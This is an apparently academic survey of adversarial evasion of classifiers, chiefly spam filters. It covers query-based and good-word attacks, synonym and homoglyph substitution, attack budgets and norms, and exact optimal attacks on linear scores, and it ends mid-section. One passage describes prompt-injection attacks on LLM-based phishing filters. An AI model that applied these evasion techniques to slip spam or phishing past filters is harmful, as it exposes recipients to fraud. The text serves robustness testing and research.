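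| Attack | Naive Bayes | Aware filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 94 | – |
| add words | 481 | 93 |
| add characters | 477 | 94 |
| synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Twenty well-chosen words were enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes. Raising the operator's loss to 100 or 1,000 made little difference to the attacked filter, because the attacks had already removed almost all of its value. On Email-Data, where more of the mail is spam, the attacks made the operator's losses from using naive Bayes larger than the gains.

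The aware filter works backwards. For each incoming message x′, it looks for spam messages that the attacker would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the attacker would send as x′

It then compares this total with the probability of x′ among legitimate mail, which the attacker can't alter. A message just below the threshold becomes suspicious if removing one friendly word would put it back above it. The aware filter also produced fewer false positives, because a spammer who could have disguised a message would have done so. A message that looks like spam but could easily have been disguised is therefore probably legitimate.

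The near-complete recovery depends on generous assumptions. The filter is given the attacker's costs, gain and method, and the attacker doesn't know that the filter has changed. The attacker also stops at the lowest-cost message that crosses the threshold, so undoing any one change would get the message blocked again. The aware filter relies on this property to recognise disguised spam. A spammer who added enough spare words that no single one mattered would therefore receive the ordinary naive Bayes verdict of "legitimate". This is another reason to include attacks that push the score further below 0 than necessary.

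Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter respond to each other for several rounds, with the spammer adding words each time. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that looked legitimate in one round became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later they looked legitimate again.

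### An attacker who can only send test messages

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek objected that real spammers don't know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, ask how well an attacker can do by sending messages and seeing only whether the filter blocks them. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and measures cost from an ideal message x0, the one with the best sales pitch:

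d(x, x0) = Σ aᵢ·|xᵢ − x0ᵢ|

This is the ℓ1 distance with a positive cost coefficient aᵢ on each feature. Lowd and Meek expect the product's name to have a higher coefficient than most other words, because a sales pitch without it sells less. They call the lowest cost of any accepted message the "minimal adversarial cost", which is the crossing distance measured with these coefficients.

Their first theorem covers linear classifiers whose features can take any real value. For any ε greater than 0, the attacker can find an accepted message whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and with the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the two starting messages.

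The proof uses the fact that the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the largest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ, because changing that feature lowers the score most per unit of cost. With the toy filter's weights and the costs above, the ratios are 1.33, 2, 2 and 1. If the features could take any real value, the attacker would change only "click" or "meeting" and reach the boundary at a cost of 5/2 = 2.5. The actual cost of 4 is higher because each word can change only once.

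The attacker finds the best ratio through queries, in four steps:

1. Change the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message sits almost exactly on the boundary, then move it 1 unit away.
3. From there, move each other feature until the verdict flips again. A feature with a large weight needs only a short move, so the length of the move reveals its weight relative to the first feature's.
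4. Return to the ideal message and move the feature with the best ratio until the filter accepts the result.

Each binary search needs only a few more queries for each extra digit of accuracy, and small errors in the weights lead only to a slightly larger change than necessary.

With presence-or-absence features, the attacker can't adjust a word's value gradually to approach the boundary. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a particular word can affect the verdict is NP-complete. But the attacker doesn't need to know all the weights. They prove in their second theorem that, if every change costs the same, a polynomial number of queries can find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

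The method starts from the accepted message and lists its differences from the ideal one. It undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one new change, whenever the filter still accepts the result. It stops when neither step works.

In the toy filter with equal costs, suppose the attacker's accepted message is "meeting, regards", which differs from the ideal message, "prize, click", in all four words. Putting "prize" back gives a score of 0, which the filter blocks, so "prize" stays out. Putting "click" back gives −2, so it can stay in. Removing "meeting" now gives 0, so it has to stay, but removing "regards" gives −1, so it can go. The attacker ends with "click, meeting", which is two changes from the ideal message, the minimum possible. This took four queries, each revealing only whether the filter blocked the message, not its score.

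The method never stops with more than twice the minimum number of changes. To see why, suppose it has stopped with more than twice as many as the best attack. This remains true if we set aside any changes the two share. Let m be the number of changes the best attack has left, and D the drop in score they must supply. The strongest of these m changes must supply at least D/m. The method has already undone every unnecessary change, so leaving out any one of its remaining changes would make the others supply less than D. There are at least 2m others, enough to form m pairs, so at least one pair supplies less than D/m. Replacing that pair with the best attack's strongest change would keep the message below the threshold, so the method would have made the swap instead of stopping.

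The argument needs equal costs. If the new change costs more than the two it replaces, the swap makes the attack more expensive.

Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, another name for logistic regression. Both had about 290,000 features and a threshold that blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The attacker could choose from 23,000 dictionary words or from a list of 1,000. These are medians:

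| Filter | Word list | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

The attacker never made more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, well within the theorem's factor of 2. Some messages still needed many changes to disguise, with a worst case of more than 700 against naive Bayes. The figures leave out runs in which the attacker never found a single word that flipped the verdict, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually get around this by starting from a different pair of messages.

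### Adding good words

Disguising one message with very few changes takes many queries. A spammer with millions of messages to send would rather have a reusable list of words that make any message look legitimate. In a second paper from 2005, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many such words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through. Their training data came from the same Hotmail system.

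When the spammer had no feedback from the filter, the choice of words made a large difference. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English worked, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best guesses were words that were much more frequent in public collections of English text than in public archives of spam.

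With feedback, the attacker first finds a message that the filter only just blocks. Adding one candidate word at a time then shows which words tip it over to "legitimate". A longer version of the attack also ranks these words by strength, by testing them against words that make a message look more like spam. The numbers of words needed were:

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
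| No queries, best word list | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Strongest good words | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it relied on a few words with very large weights, and an attacker who found them needed fewer than a third as many words to evade it as to evade naive Bayes. Which filter is better therefore depends on whether the attacker can send queries.

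Querying the filter also takes effort, which the distance doesn't measure. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails reasonable if the resulting word list gets 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A tester who sets a distance budget should probably also set a limit on queries.

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. In a separate test, attackers added up to 100 words per message. Naive Bayes then blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much attacked spam as they had before the attack. Lowd and Meek call these results preliminary, and they assume that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

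### When a synonym costs nothing

The studies make a test's budget easier to interpret, but their costs depend on assumptions. In the basic models, the attacker knows which features the filter uses and can change each one separately. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that this is an idealisation, and in their spam experiments they limited the attacker mostly to words that anyone could guess. Neither group measured what spammers actually lose by changing a word. The value of 20 for a delivered message and the cost of 1 per word were chosen for the experiment, so it makes sense to repeat a test with other values to see if the verdict changes.

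The models also assume that the cost of two changes together is the sum of their separate costs. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), point out that this assumption fails when one word can replace another. Replacing "money" with "cash" changes two features, because one word disappears and another appears. The sum counts both changes, although the message means the same as before. Swapping letters has a similar effect, since people can still read "claerance" as "clearance".

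Li and Vorobeychik therefore assign each feature i a class Fᵢ of features that can stand in for it, such as synonyms or misspellings, and define the cost as

c(x, x0) = Σᵢ min aᵢ·|xⱼ − x0ᵢ|, over all j in Fᵢ that the attacker has changed

A feature adds nothing to the total if the attacker changed no member of its class. It also adds nothing if a substitute now has the feature's original value, because the difference is then zero. Deleting a word without replacing it still counts in full.

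In the toy filter, suppose "award" is a synonym of "prize" and has a weight of 0. With additive costs, the swap costs 3 for deleting "prize" and 1 for adding "award", so it is never worth making. With the new cost function, the swap costs 0 and lowers the score from 5 to 1. Deleting "click" then lowers the score to −1. The minimum cost of evasion falls from 4 to 1, so an attacker with a budget of 3 can now evade the filter.

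Setting the cost of every substitute to zero probably goes too far, because a misspelled advertisement may put off some customers. A tester could instead assign a small cost to each swap. Dalvi and colleagues had already done something similar in their synonym attack, where each feature was a position in the message and its value was the word in that position. Replacing a word then changed one feature, at a cost of 1, and the total cost was still the sum of the costs of the individual changes.

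In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) found that attacks that substituted letters in emails from the Enron corpus took much less effort than the additive cost implied. The difference grew with the size of the classes of substitutes, and the error rates of four kinds of classifier under attack rose as the classes expanded to allow substitutions of up to two, three and four letters.

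The 2014 experiments also cast doubt on the common practice of dropping words that add little to a filter's accuracy. The filter ignores every dropped word, so an attacker may be able to use any of them as a substitute for a word that it scores. Under attack, filters generally had the lowest error when they used more words than designers would choose from ordinary accuracy tests.

One response is to merge each class of substitutes into a single feature that records whether any of its members is present, so that swapping "prize" for "award" no longer changes the score. This often beat existing robust classifiers on the Enron emails, but it did relatively badly on Ling-Spam. It also depends on the designer anticipating the spammer's substitutes.

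### Spam filters in 2025 and 2026

Many newer filters use neural networks that read words in context, but researchers can still evade them. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) attacked six deep-learning filters on three email collections by changing characters, words, sentences and whole paragraphs. They found weaknesses without using the filters' internal weights, and report that attacks work better when the attacker first estimates which words matter most to the verdict. This resembles the 2005 search for good words, though the filters are more complicated.

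*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) shows why whether readers notice a change matters more to a spammer than how large the change is. In its tests, BERT, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text, classified 99.0% of unaltered text messages correctly. Visible changes lowered accuracy only slightly, to 94.1% with extra spaces and 96.9% with inserted characters. But accuracy fell to 41.3% when the attacker used homoglyphs, characters from other alphabets that look the same as ordinary letters. The most damaging of these changes therefore has almost no drawback for the spammer, however many characters it replaces, because readers don't notice it. Three older kinds of classifier, including an SVM, fell below 20% accuracy under every attack.

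Large language models can also work as filters. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, all since superseded, and reported accuracy of up to 95% but attack success rates of 10% to 40%. One test used emails translated into other languages. The models caught at least as large a share of the phishing emails as they did in English, but in most cases they also blocked more legitimate emails. The percentages for this test are all consistent with a set of only 9 phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, so its detection rates are very uncertain.

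The study also used prompt injection, in which an email contains instructions addressed to the model. Such an attack is hard to measure word by word, because an instruction may work only as a whole sentence, and the same words in another order may do nothing.

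## What the bound does and how large it should be

Without a budget, minimising a linear score has no solution if the features can take any real value. Moving the input one unit in the direction opposite to the weight vector w lowers the score by the length of w, and the attacker can repeat this step forever.

Limits on each feature give the problem a solution, but not a useful one. In the toy filter every feature is 0 or 1, so the lowest score comes from deleting every word with a positive weight and adding every word with a negative weight. This gives (0, 0, 1, 1), the message "meeting, regards", which scores −4. Starting from any other spam message would give the same answer, because x0 no longer appears in the problem. This message also contains no advertising, so the filter correctly accepts it.

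A budget keeps the answer near x0 only if the budget is small enough. In the toy filter, a budget of 4 words excludes no messages. Even with a budget of 2, one of the best attacks on "prize, click" is the empty message.

### What the distance stands for

Testers use the bound for four purposes, and each suggests a different way to choose its size. Biggio and colleagues mention three: representing the attacker's effort, preserving the meaning of a spam message, and varying the strength of a simulated attack. Research on images added a fourth, keeping people from noticing the change.

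To keep the input malicious, the tester has to know how much a message can change before it stops working as an advertisement. Suppose the toy message has to contain "prize". The spammer can still delete "click" and add "meeting" and "regards", but this only lowers the score to 0, where the filter still blocks the message, and a larger budget doesn't help. Without that requirement, two changes are enough to evade the filter. Whether the message must contain "prize" therefore matters more here than the size of the budget, and the tester still has to decide whether "award" would do instead.

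When the bound represents the attacker's effort, the costs in the spam studies set an upper limit on it, because a rational spammer won't spend more on disguising a message than its delivery is worth.

A tester can ask people whether they notice a change. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, did this for paper ballots. Their classifiers label each scanned bubble as filled in or blank. The attacker controls a printer and adds faint noise to blank bubbles before voters receive their ballots. Six election security experts reviewed printed examples and decided by majority vote which noise level counted as imperceptible for each kind of attack. Researchers who use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, already have a conventional limit of 8/255 of the pixel range.

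A bound used only to vary the attack's strength needs no single correct value. In their PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add between 0 and 50 keywords to a file. Real attackers have no obvious reason to stop at 50, because inserting comments into a PDF is easy. The range only has to be wide enough for the security evaluation curve to show where each classifier fails.

### A budget needs a norm and a scale

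The ballot images have 40 × 50 = 2,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. The experts' budgets look nothing like one another, and they permit very different changes:

| Norm | Budget | What the attacker could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | 1 | change one pixel by any amount |
| ℓ1 | 20 | switch 20 pixels between black and white |
| ℓ2 | 2 | switch 4 pixels between black and white |
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 | change all 2,000 pixels by about 6% of the range |

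An attack that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget on every pixel exceeds the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, with an ℓ1 distance of about 125 and an ℓ2 distance of about 2.8. Switching a single pixel between black and white changes it by almost sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. Any change within the ℓ0 budget also fits within the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, so an optimal one-pixel attack can't lower the score more than an optimal attack under either of those norms.

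The norm also affects what a change looks like. Biggio and Roli explain that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits normally produce a slight blur over the whole image, while an ℓ1 limit produces scattered specks. In a test on handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels. An attacker could change every pixel by about 6 levels, or switch nearly 20 pixels between black and white.

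The size of the bound depends on the units as much as on the norm. Those 5,000 grey levels become 19.6 when pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. This conversion is harmless because all pixels share one scale, but other kinds of features often have different scales.

Suppose a designer adds message length to the toy filter as a fifth feature. If she measures it in characters, an ℓ1 budget of 2 lets the attacker add two characters. If she measures it in thousands of characters and multiplies its weight by 1,000, every message keeps its score, but the same budget now allows 2,000 extra characters. Rescaling a feature has the same effect as changing its cost coefficient, so the choice of units determines how much of the budget each change uses, even if the tester never thinks about units.

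### Limits other than distance

Box constraints keep pixel values between 0 and 255, and Biggio and Roli point out that they can also freeze a feature if the tester sets both its limits to its original value. The tester can then confine an attack to the object in a photograph and leave the background unchanged, which matters if someone is going to build the altered object. Requiring a spam message to keep the word "prize" works the same way.

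Some features can only increase, such as the keyword counts in the PDF experiment. Removing an embedded object tends to corrupt the file, but the format lets anyone append a new version with extra objects. If an attacker can likewise only add words in the toy filter, the score cannot fall below 2. A report that the filter withstood a budget of 100 words would then be true but badly misleading if it didn't mention that deletions were banned.

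Features may also depend on one another. A lender's classifier might use an applicant's debt, income and debt-to-income ratio. If the debt is 20,000 and the income is 40,000, the ratio is 0.5. An attack that lowers the ratio to 0.3 without changing the other two features produces a combination of values that no applicant could have.

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write such rules as inequalities, each of which keeps a differentiable but not necessarily linear function of the features below a limit. The method looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the classifier and satisfies every rule, and an attack counts as a success only if it does both. Satisfying the rules matters because some systems check them separately. An industrial plant, for example, may compare its sensor readings with known physical relationships, and an attack that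 ignores those relationships can fool the classifier and still set off an alarm.

Nishad and colleagues mainly compute a single change that works on many inputs at once. On data from lending, network traffic, medical diagnosis and industrial systems, their success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's. At the upper end, a tester using the older method would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness. They also propose a way to learn the rules from data when nobody has written them down. That seems riskier, since an attacker may be free to break a pattern found in past data.

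### From feature vectors to real files

An attack on features produces a list of numbers, but a spammer has to send an email. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. Software can turn any object into a vector, but the reverse is often hard because many emails share one vector and some vectors match no object.

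For word features and PDF keywords, Biggio and colleagues could build the file directly from the vector. They warn that this is harder with n-grams, which are short sequences that overlap, so one edit changes several of them. They suggest altering the real object at every step of the search and keeping its vector as close as possible to the intended one.

Edits to real objects can also add features the attacker didn't want, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose the toy spammer deletes "prize" and "click" and then adds "meeting" by pasting the sentence "Click below to join the meeting". She expected a score of −3 but gets −1 because the sentence brings back "click".

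Pierazzi and colleagues say that anyone designing an attack on real objects should state four kinds of constraint:

- which changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it;
- what the object must still do, which automated tests can check;
- whether it looks plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which processing it must survive before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

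None of these is a distance. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on Android malware detectors that added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. The app still worked, but a simple check for unused permissions could have undone the attack. The attack also limited the number of feature changes, a limit they consider less relevant for real objects. Their own method transplants working code from one program into another. It evaded the malware detector DREBIN and a hardened version of it, and took a few minutes per app on average.

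Ballots show how much the fourth constraint can matter. Kamal and colleagues attacked a linear SVM and three neural networks, first on screen and then after printing, scanning and noise removal. They used 1,000 bubbles, half of them blank and half filled. The table gives the share that each classifier still read correctly, with the on-screen figure before the printed one:

| Classifier | Printed, no attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack |
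| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear SVM | 97.7% | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 97.2% | 0% → 100% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0% → 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.6% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97.1% | 0% → 98.9% |
| CaiT | 99.4% | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% |

On screen, ℓ2 was the most effective norm, or tied for most effective, against all four classifiers. On paper, ℓ1 was the most effective against the three networks, although it had almost no effect on ResNet-20, and ℓ2 was the most effective against the linear SVM. The ℓ∞ attack on VGG-16 succeeded every time on screen but failed every time on paper, so on-screen results can be a poor guide to choosing a norm for printed attacks.

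Kamal and colleagues say that the models often misread every altered blank bubble as filled and still read the filled ones correctly, so a figure of 50% doesn't mean that the classifier was guessing. In those cases, an attacker who only needs blank bubbles to count as votes succeeds completely.

The ranking of norms also depends on which budgets the experts accepted. They accepted an ℓ1 budget of 20 when the next option was 200, and an ℓ0 budget of 1 when the next option was 10. A finer set of options might have produced a different ranking.

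### Objections to small norm balls

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of x0 under a given norm. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may alter it only within a small norm ball around it. They argue that these rules rarely match a real security problem.

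They instead ask what the attacker can do, and distinguish five cases. In the first, the attacker must make an undetectable change to a given input. In the second, the attacker can make any change that preserves the input's content. In the other three, the attacker can send any input that looks genuine, any input that carries the required content, or any input at all.

Spammers and malware authors belong in the fourth case. They need to deliver an advertisement or a working program, but they don't have to stay close to an earlier version. Image spam was composed from scratch. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to preserve its content but can crop the picture heavily, since the viewers won't mind. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

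Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need an undetectable change and found no convincing example. The ballots come close, because the attacker has to start from a blank bubble and a voter who notices tampering may report it.

Even where visibility matters, ℓp norms measure it badly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under any of these norms. Two images can be at the same ℓ2 distance from an original when one looks nearly identical to it and the other is obviously damaged, so a larger ball would admit both kinds.

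An error rate averaged over random starting points can also understate how often an attacker succeeds if she can choose x0. In the earlier example, filter A's four test messages had crossing distances of 1, 1, 6 and 6 words. An attacker with a budget of 1 gets half of them through if they are unrelated messages, but if they are four versions of one advertisement, she can pick an easy version and always succeed.

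Gilmer and colleagues criticise bounds that nobody has justified. They exempt some earlier spam research that limited the number of changed words, because it gave a realistic reason for the limit. A tester can answer the criticism by saying which attacker a budget represents.

A ball may also be too large. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits until people read them differently. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, a total change of at most 5,100 grey levels, which is about what Biggio and colleagues allowed in their digit test.

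Tramèr and colleagues measured how often a change within the budget makes people see a different digit. For each of 100 test images, their automated attack found the nearest image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used that image to alter the original within the budget. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of the people they asked agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automated attack succeeded on 21% of images and changes made by hand succeeded on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

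They then tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, no change within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 could alter its correct answer. It agreed with people on only 60% of the images altered by the automated attack and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, but the classifier was still giving the old label to images that had become different digits, which a standard robustness test would have counted as a success.

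A better distance would help, but a perfect one probably can't be constructed. It would have to place every input of x0's class closer to x0 than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a tester who had one could label any new input by finding the nearest known example.

### What a small ball is still good for

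One reply is that security requires resisting small changes, even if that isn't enough. Gilmer and colleagues themselves use the principle that a stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one. A spammer who can rewrite a whole message can also change just two words, so a filter that fails against two-word changes fails against her too.

The altered input must correspond to a real object that the attacker can make, and it must keep its true class. If the budget is large enough to turn an image of a 3 into a 5, a classifier that gives the same answer for every input within the budget will misclassify some of them. The second condition therefore limits how large a useful budget can be, and the limit varies by input.

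Another reply is that budgets help testers compare attacks or defences. Biggio and Roli argue that testing over a range of budgets makes such comparisons fairer, and this holds even if no real attacker would respect those budgets. But the classifiers being compared must face the same norm, scale and constraints. Two spam filters with different vocabularies can share a limit on edits to the email itself, but the same ℓ2 limit on their feature vectors may allow different edits for each filter.

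### Changes that leave the true score alone

For linear classifiers, one can calculate how much of a test result comes from inputs whose true class may have changed. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, assume that the true labels also come from a linear score, with weights u. They call an attack "consistent" if it changes the classifier's decision without changing the true score, so the change δ to the input satisfies u·δ = 0.

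For such a change, w·δ equals (w − μu)·δ for any number μ, because the extra term is zero. The attacker might as well be facing a classifier with weights w − μu, and one unit of budget can move its score by at most the dual norm of those weights. The μ that makes this norm smallest gives the true limit. A consistent attack with budget d therefore exists if and only if

d · min over μ of ‖w − μu‖\* ≥ |g(x0)|

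An unrestricted attack can succeed when d·‖w‖\* ≥ |g(x0)|, counting reaching the boundary as success. Vilucchio and his co-authors leave out the constant b, but including it only changes the value of g(x0). With an ℓ2 budget, the minimum is the length of the part of w perpendicular to u.

Suppose the toy filter's features could take any real value, and that only "prize" and "click" determine whether a message is really spam, with true weights u = (2, 1, 0, 0). The best μ is 2, which leaves

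w − 2u = (4, 2, −2, −1) − (4, 2, 0, 0) = (0, 0, −2, −1)

This vector has length √5 ≈ 2.24, compared with 5 for w, so the crossing distance rises from 5/5 = 1 to 5/√5 ≈ 2.24. The remaining weights belong to "meeting" and "regards", which the filter treats as signs of legitimate mail although they have nothing to do with whether the message is spam. An attacker who has to use actual words can add each of these only once, which lowers the score no further than 2.

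If a filter's weights and constant were exactly proportional to the true ones, the minimum would be 0 and no consistent attack would exist at any budget. An ordinary test would still report evasions once the budget was large enough, but each of those messages would no longer be spam.

Vilucchio and colleagues also show that if the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the labels contain no noise, consistent attacks with budget d cause the same error rate as unrestricted attacks with budget ρd. Here ρ is the minimum divided by ‖w‖\*, and it is about 0.45 in the toy example. But if the inputs have a length of about 1 and the ℓ2 budget stays fixed, the probability that a consistent attack exists approaches 1 as the number of features grows, for a typical classifier whose weights differ even slightly in direction from the true ones. Classifiers with few non-zero weights can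 be an exception.

The definition is stricter than a security test needs. Deleting "click" lowers the true score of a spam message, so a consistent attack can't delete the word, even if the message would still be spam without it. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their error rates as lower bounds on the damage from label-preserving attacks, with the ordinary rates as upper bounds. In the toy example, the smallest change that fools the filter and keeps the message spam is therefore between 1 and 2.24 long.

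A tester can't calculate the lower bound for a real filter, because nobody knows u. But she can ask people to read a sample of the altered messages at each budget, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits, and stop raising the budget when readers no longer call the messages spam.

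## Solving the problem exactly for a linear score

A tester usually has to search for the lowest-score attack. For a linear score she can calculate it, because a given change moves the score by the same amount whatever message it starts from. Let δ = x − x0 be the change. Then

g(x0 + δ) = w·(x0 + δ) + b = g(x0) + w·δ

The attacker can't change g(x0), so they must make w·δ as low as possible within the budget. Biggio and colleagues designed their attack to move against the gradient, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest. The gradient of a linear score is w at every point, so the attacker can keep moving in the same direction, at least until they reach a limit on some feature.

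### How far a budget moves the score

Hölder's inequality gives the limit. Write ‖v‖_p for (Σ|vᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which is the ℓ1 length of v when p = 1, the ℓ2 length when p = 2, and approaches the ℓ∞ length as p grows. If 1/p + 1/q = 1, then

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p

So ℓ2 pairs with itself, and ℓ1 pairs with ℓ∞. If the attacker measures changes in one norm of a pair, the other norm of w is the dual norm ‖w‖\*. Since δ is at most d_max long,

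g(x0 + δ) ≥ g(x0) − d_max·‖w‖\*

To see that the attacker can reach this limit, take the three common norms one at a time, with a budget of d.

With an ℓ∞ budget, no feature can move by more than d, so changing feature i lowers the score by at most d·|wᵢ|. Moving one feature doesn't limit how far the others can move, so the attacker moves every feature by the full d, downwards if its weight is positive and upwards if it is negative. The score falls by d times the sum of the absolute weights.

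With an ℓ1 budget, changing one feature leaves less of the budget for the others. Moving feature i by one unit lowers the score by at most |wᵢ|, so the attacker uses the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight. If several features tie, any split between them works equally well.

With an ℓ2 budget, w·δ equals ‖w‖·‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine reaches its minimum of −1 when δ points directly away from w. The best change is therefore −d·w/‖w‖, which moves each feature in proportion to its weight.

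One formula covers all the norms with p greater than 1:

δᵢ = −d · sign(wᵢ) · (|wᵢ| / ‖w‖_q)^(q−1)

At q = 1 the exponent is 0 and every feature with a non-zero weight moves by the same amount, which is the ℓ∞ attack. At q = 2 each feature moves in proportion to its weight. As q grows, the movement concentrates on the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the limit is the ℓ1 attack. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the same maximum for a general gradient, where it holds only approximately.

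Setting the lowest score to 0 gives the crossing-distance formula, g(x0)/‖w‖\*. For the toy filter, with weights (4, 2, −2, −1) and features that can take any real value, the three attacks reach the boundary at these inputs:

| Distance | Dual norm of w | Crossing distance | Input at that distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | (0.44, 0.44, 0.56, 0.56) |
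| ℓ1 | 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (−0.25, 1, 0, 0) |

All three inputs score exactly 0, so the attacker has to go slightly farther.

With this formula, analysing a whole test set takes little computation. The tester computes the dual norm once and divides each message's score by it. An attack with budget d gets the same messages through as raising the filter's threshold by d·‖w‖\*, except for messages that land exactly on the boundary. The messages have the same order of difficulty under every norm, since changing the norm changes only the divisor.

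With more than two classes, the tester repeats the calculation for each rival class. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the crossing distance as the smallest value, over all rival classes l, of

(f_k(x0) − f_l(x0)) / ‖w_k − w_l‖\*

where k is the class the classifier currently assigns. The nearest rival needn't be the one with the second-highest score. If one rival trails by 2 and its weights differ from the current class's by a vector of length 1, it is 2 away. Another may trail by 3 but have a difference of length 3, which puts it only 1 away.

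### A distance that weighs features together

The same derivation works for a general quadratic distance, usually called a Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, x0) = √(δᵀCδ)

Here C is a symmetric positive definite matrix, so δᵀCδ is positive for every δ other than zero. If C is the identity matrix, this is the ℓ2 distance. Larger diagonal entries increase the length of changes to individual features. The off-diagonal entries increase or reduce the length of changes to several features at once. For example, an entry of 0.9 linking "prize" and "award", with ones on the diagonal, reduces the length of a swap between them from 1.41 to 0.45. This is one way to represent a synonym swap that does the spammer little harm.

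To solve this case, factor C as AᵀA and let u = Aδ. The distance is then the ordinary length of u, and the ℓ2 solution applies. Translating back to δ gives

dual norm = √(wᵀC⁻¹w)

best change = −d · C⁻¹w / √(wᵀC⁻¹w)

Suppose changing "prize" by one unit counts as a distance of 2, and changing any other word by one unit counts as 1. The diagonal of C is then (4, 1, 1, 1), and the dual norm is √(16/4 + 4 + 4 + 1) = √13 ≈ 3.61. The crossing distance rises from 1 to 5/3.61 ≈ 1.39. The best change is proportional to (−1, −2, 2, 1), so "click" and "meeting" change by twice as many units as "prize", although "prize" has the largest weight.

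Statisticians normally set C to the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. In that case wᵀC⁻¹w is the variance of the score, so the crossing distance is the message's score divided by the standard deviation of scores in the data. This removes the problem of units. But it also assigns a large distance to changes in rare words, because they vary little in the data, even though a spammer can type a rare word as easily as a common one.

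A defender probably couldn't work out C from real attacks on a linear filter alone, because any change that lowers a linear score is the best possible change for some choice of C. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proves a broader result for linear models with this kind of distance. If any two of the attacker's knowledge, capability and objective are fixed, some choice of the third makes the observed attack optimal. The paper's software reproduced attacks on linear models almost perfectly, but on real data the attackers it inferred were often farther from the true ones than its starting guess was.

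### Limits on each feature

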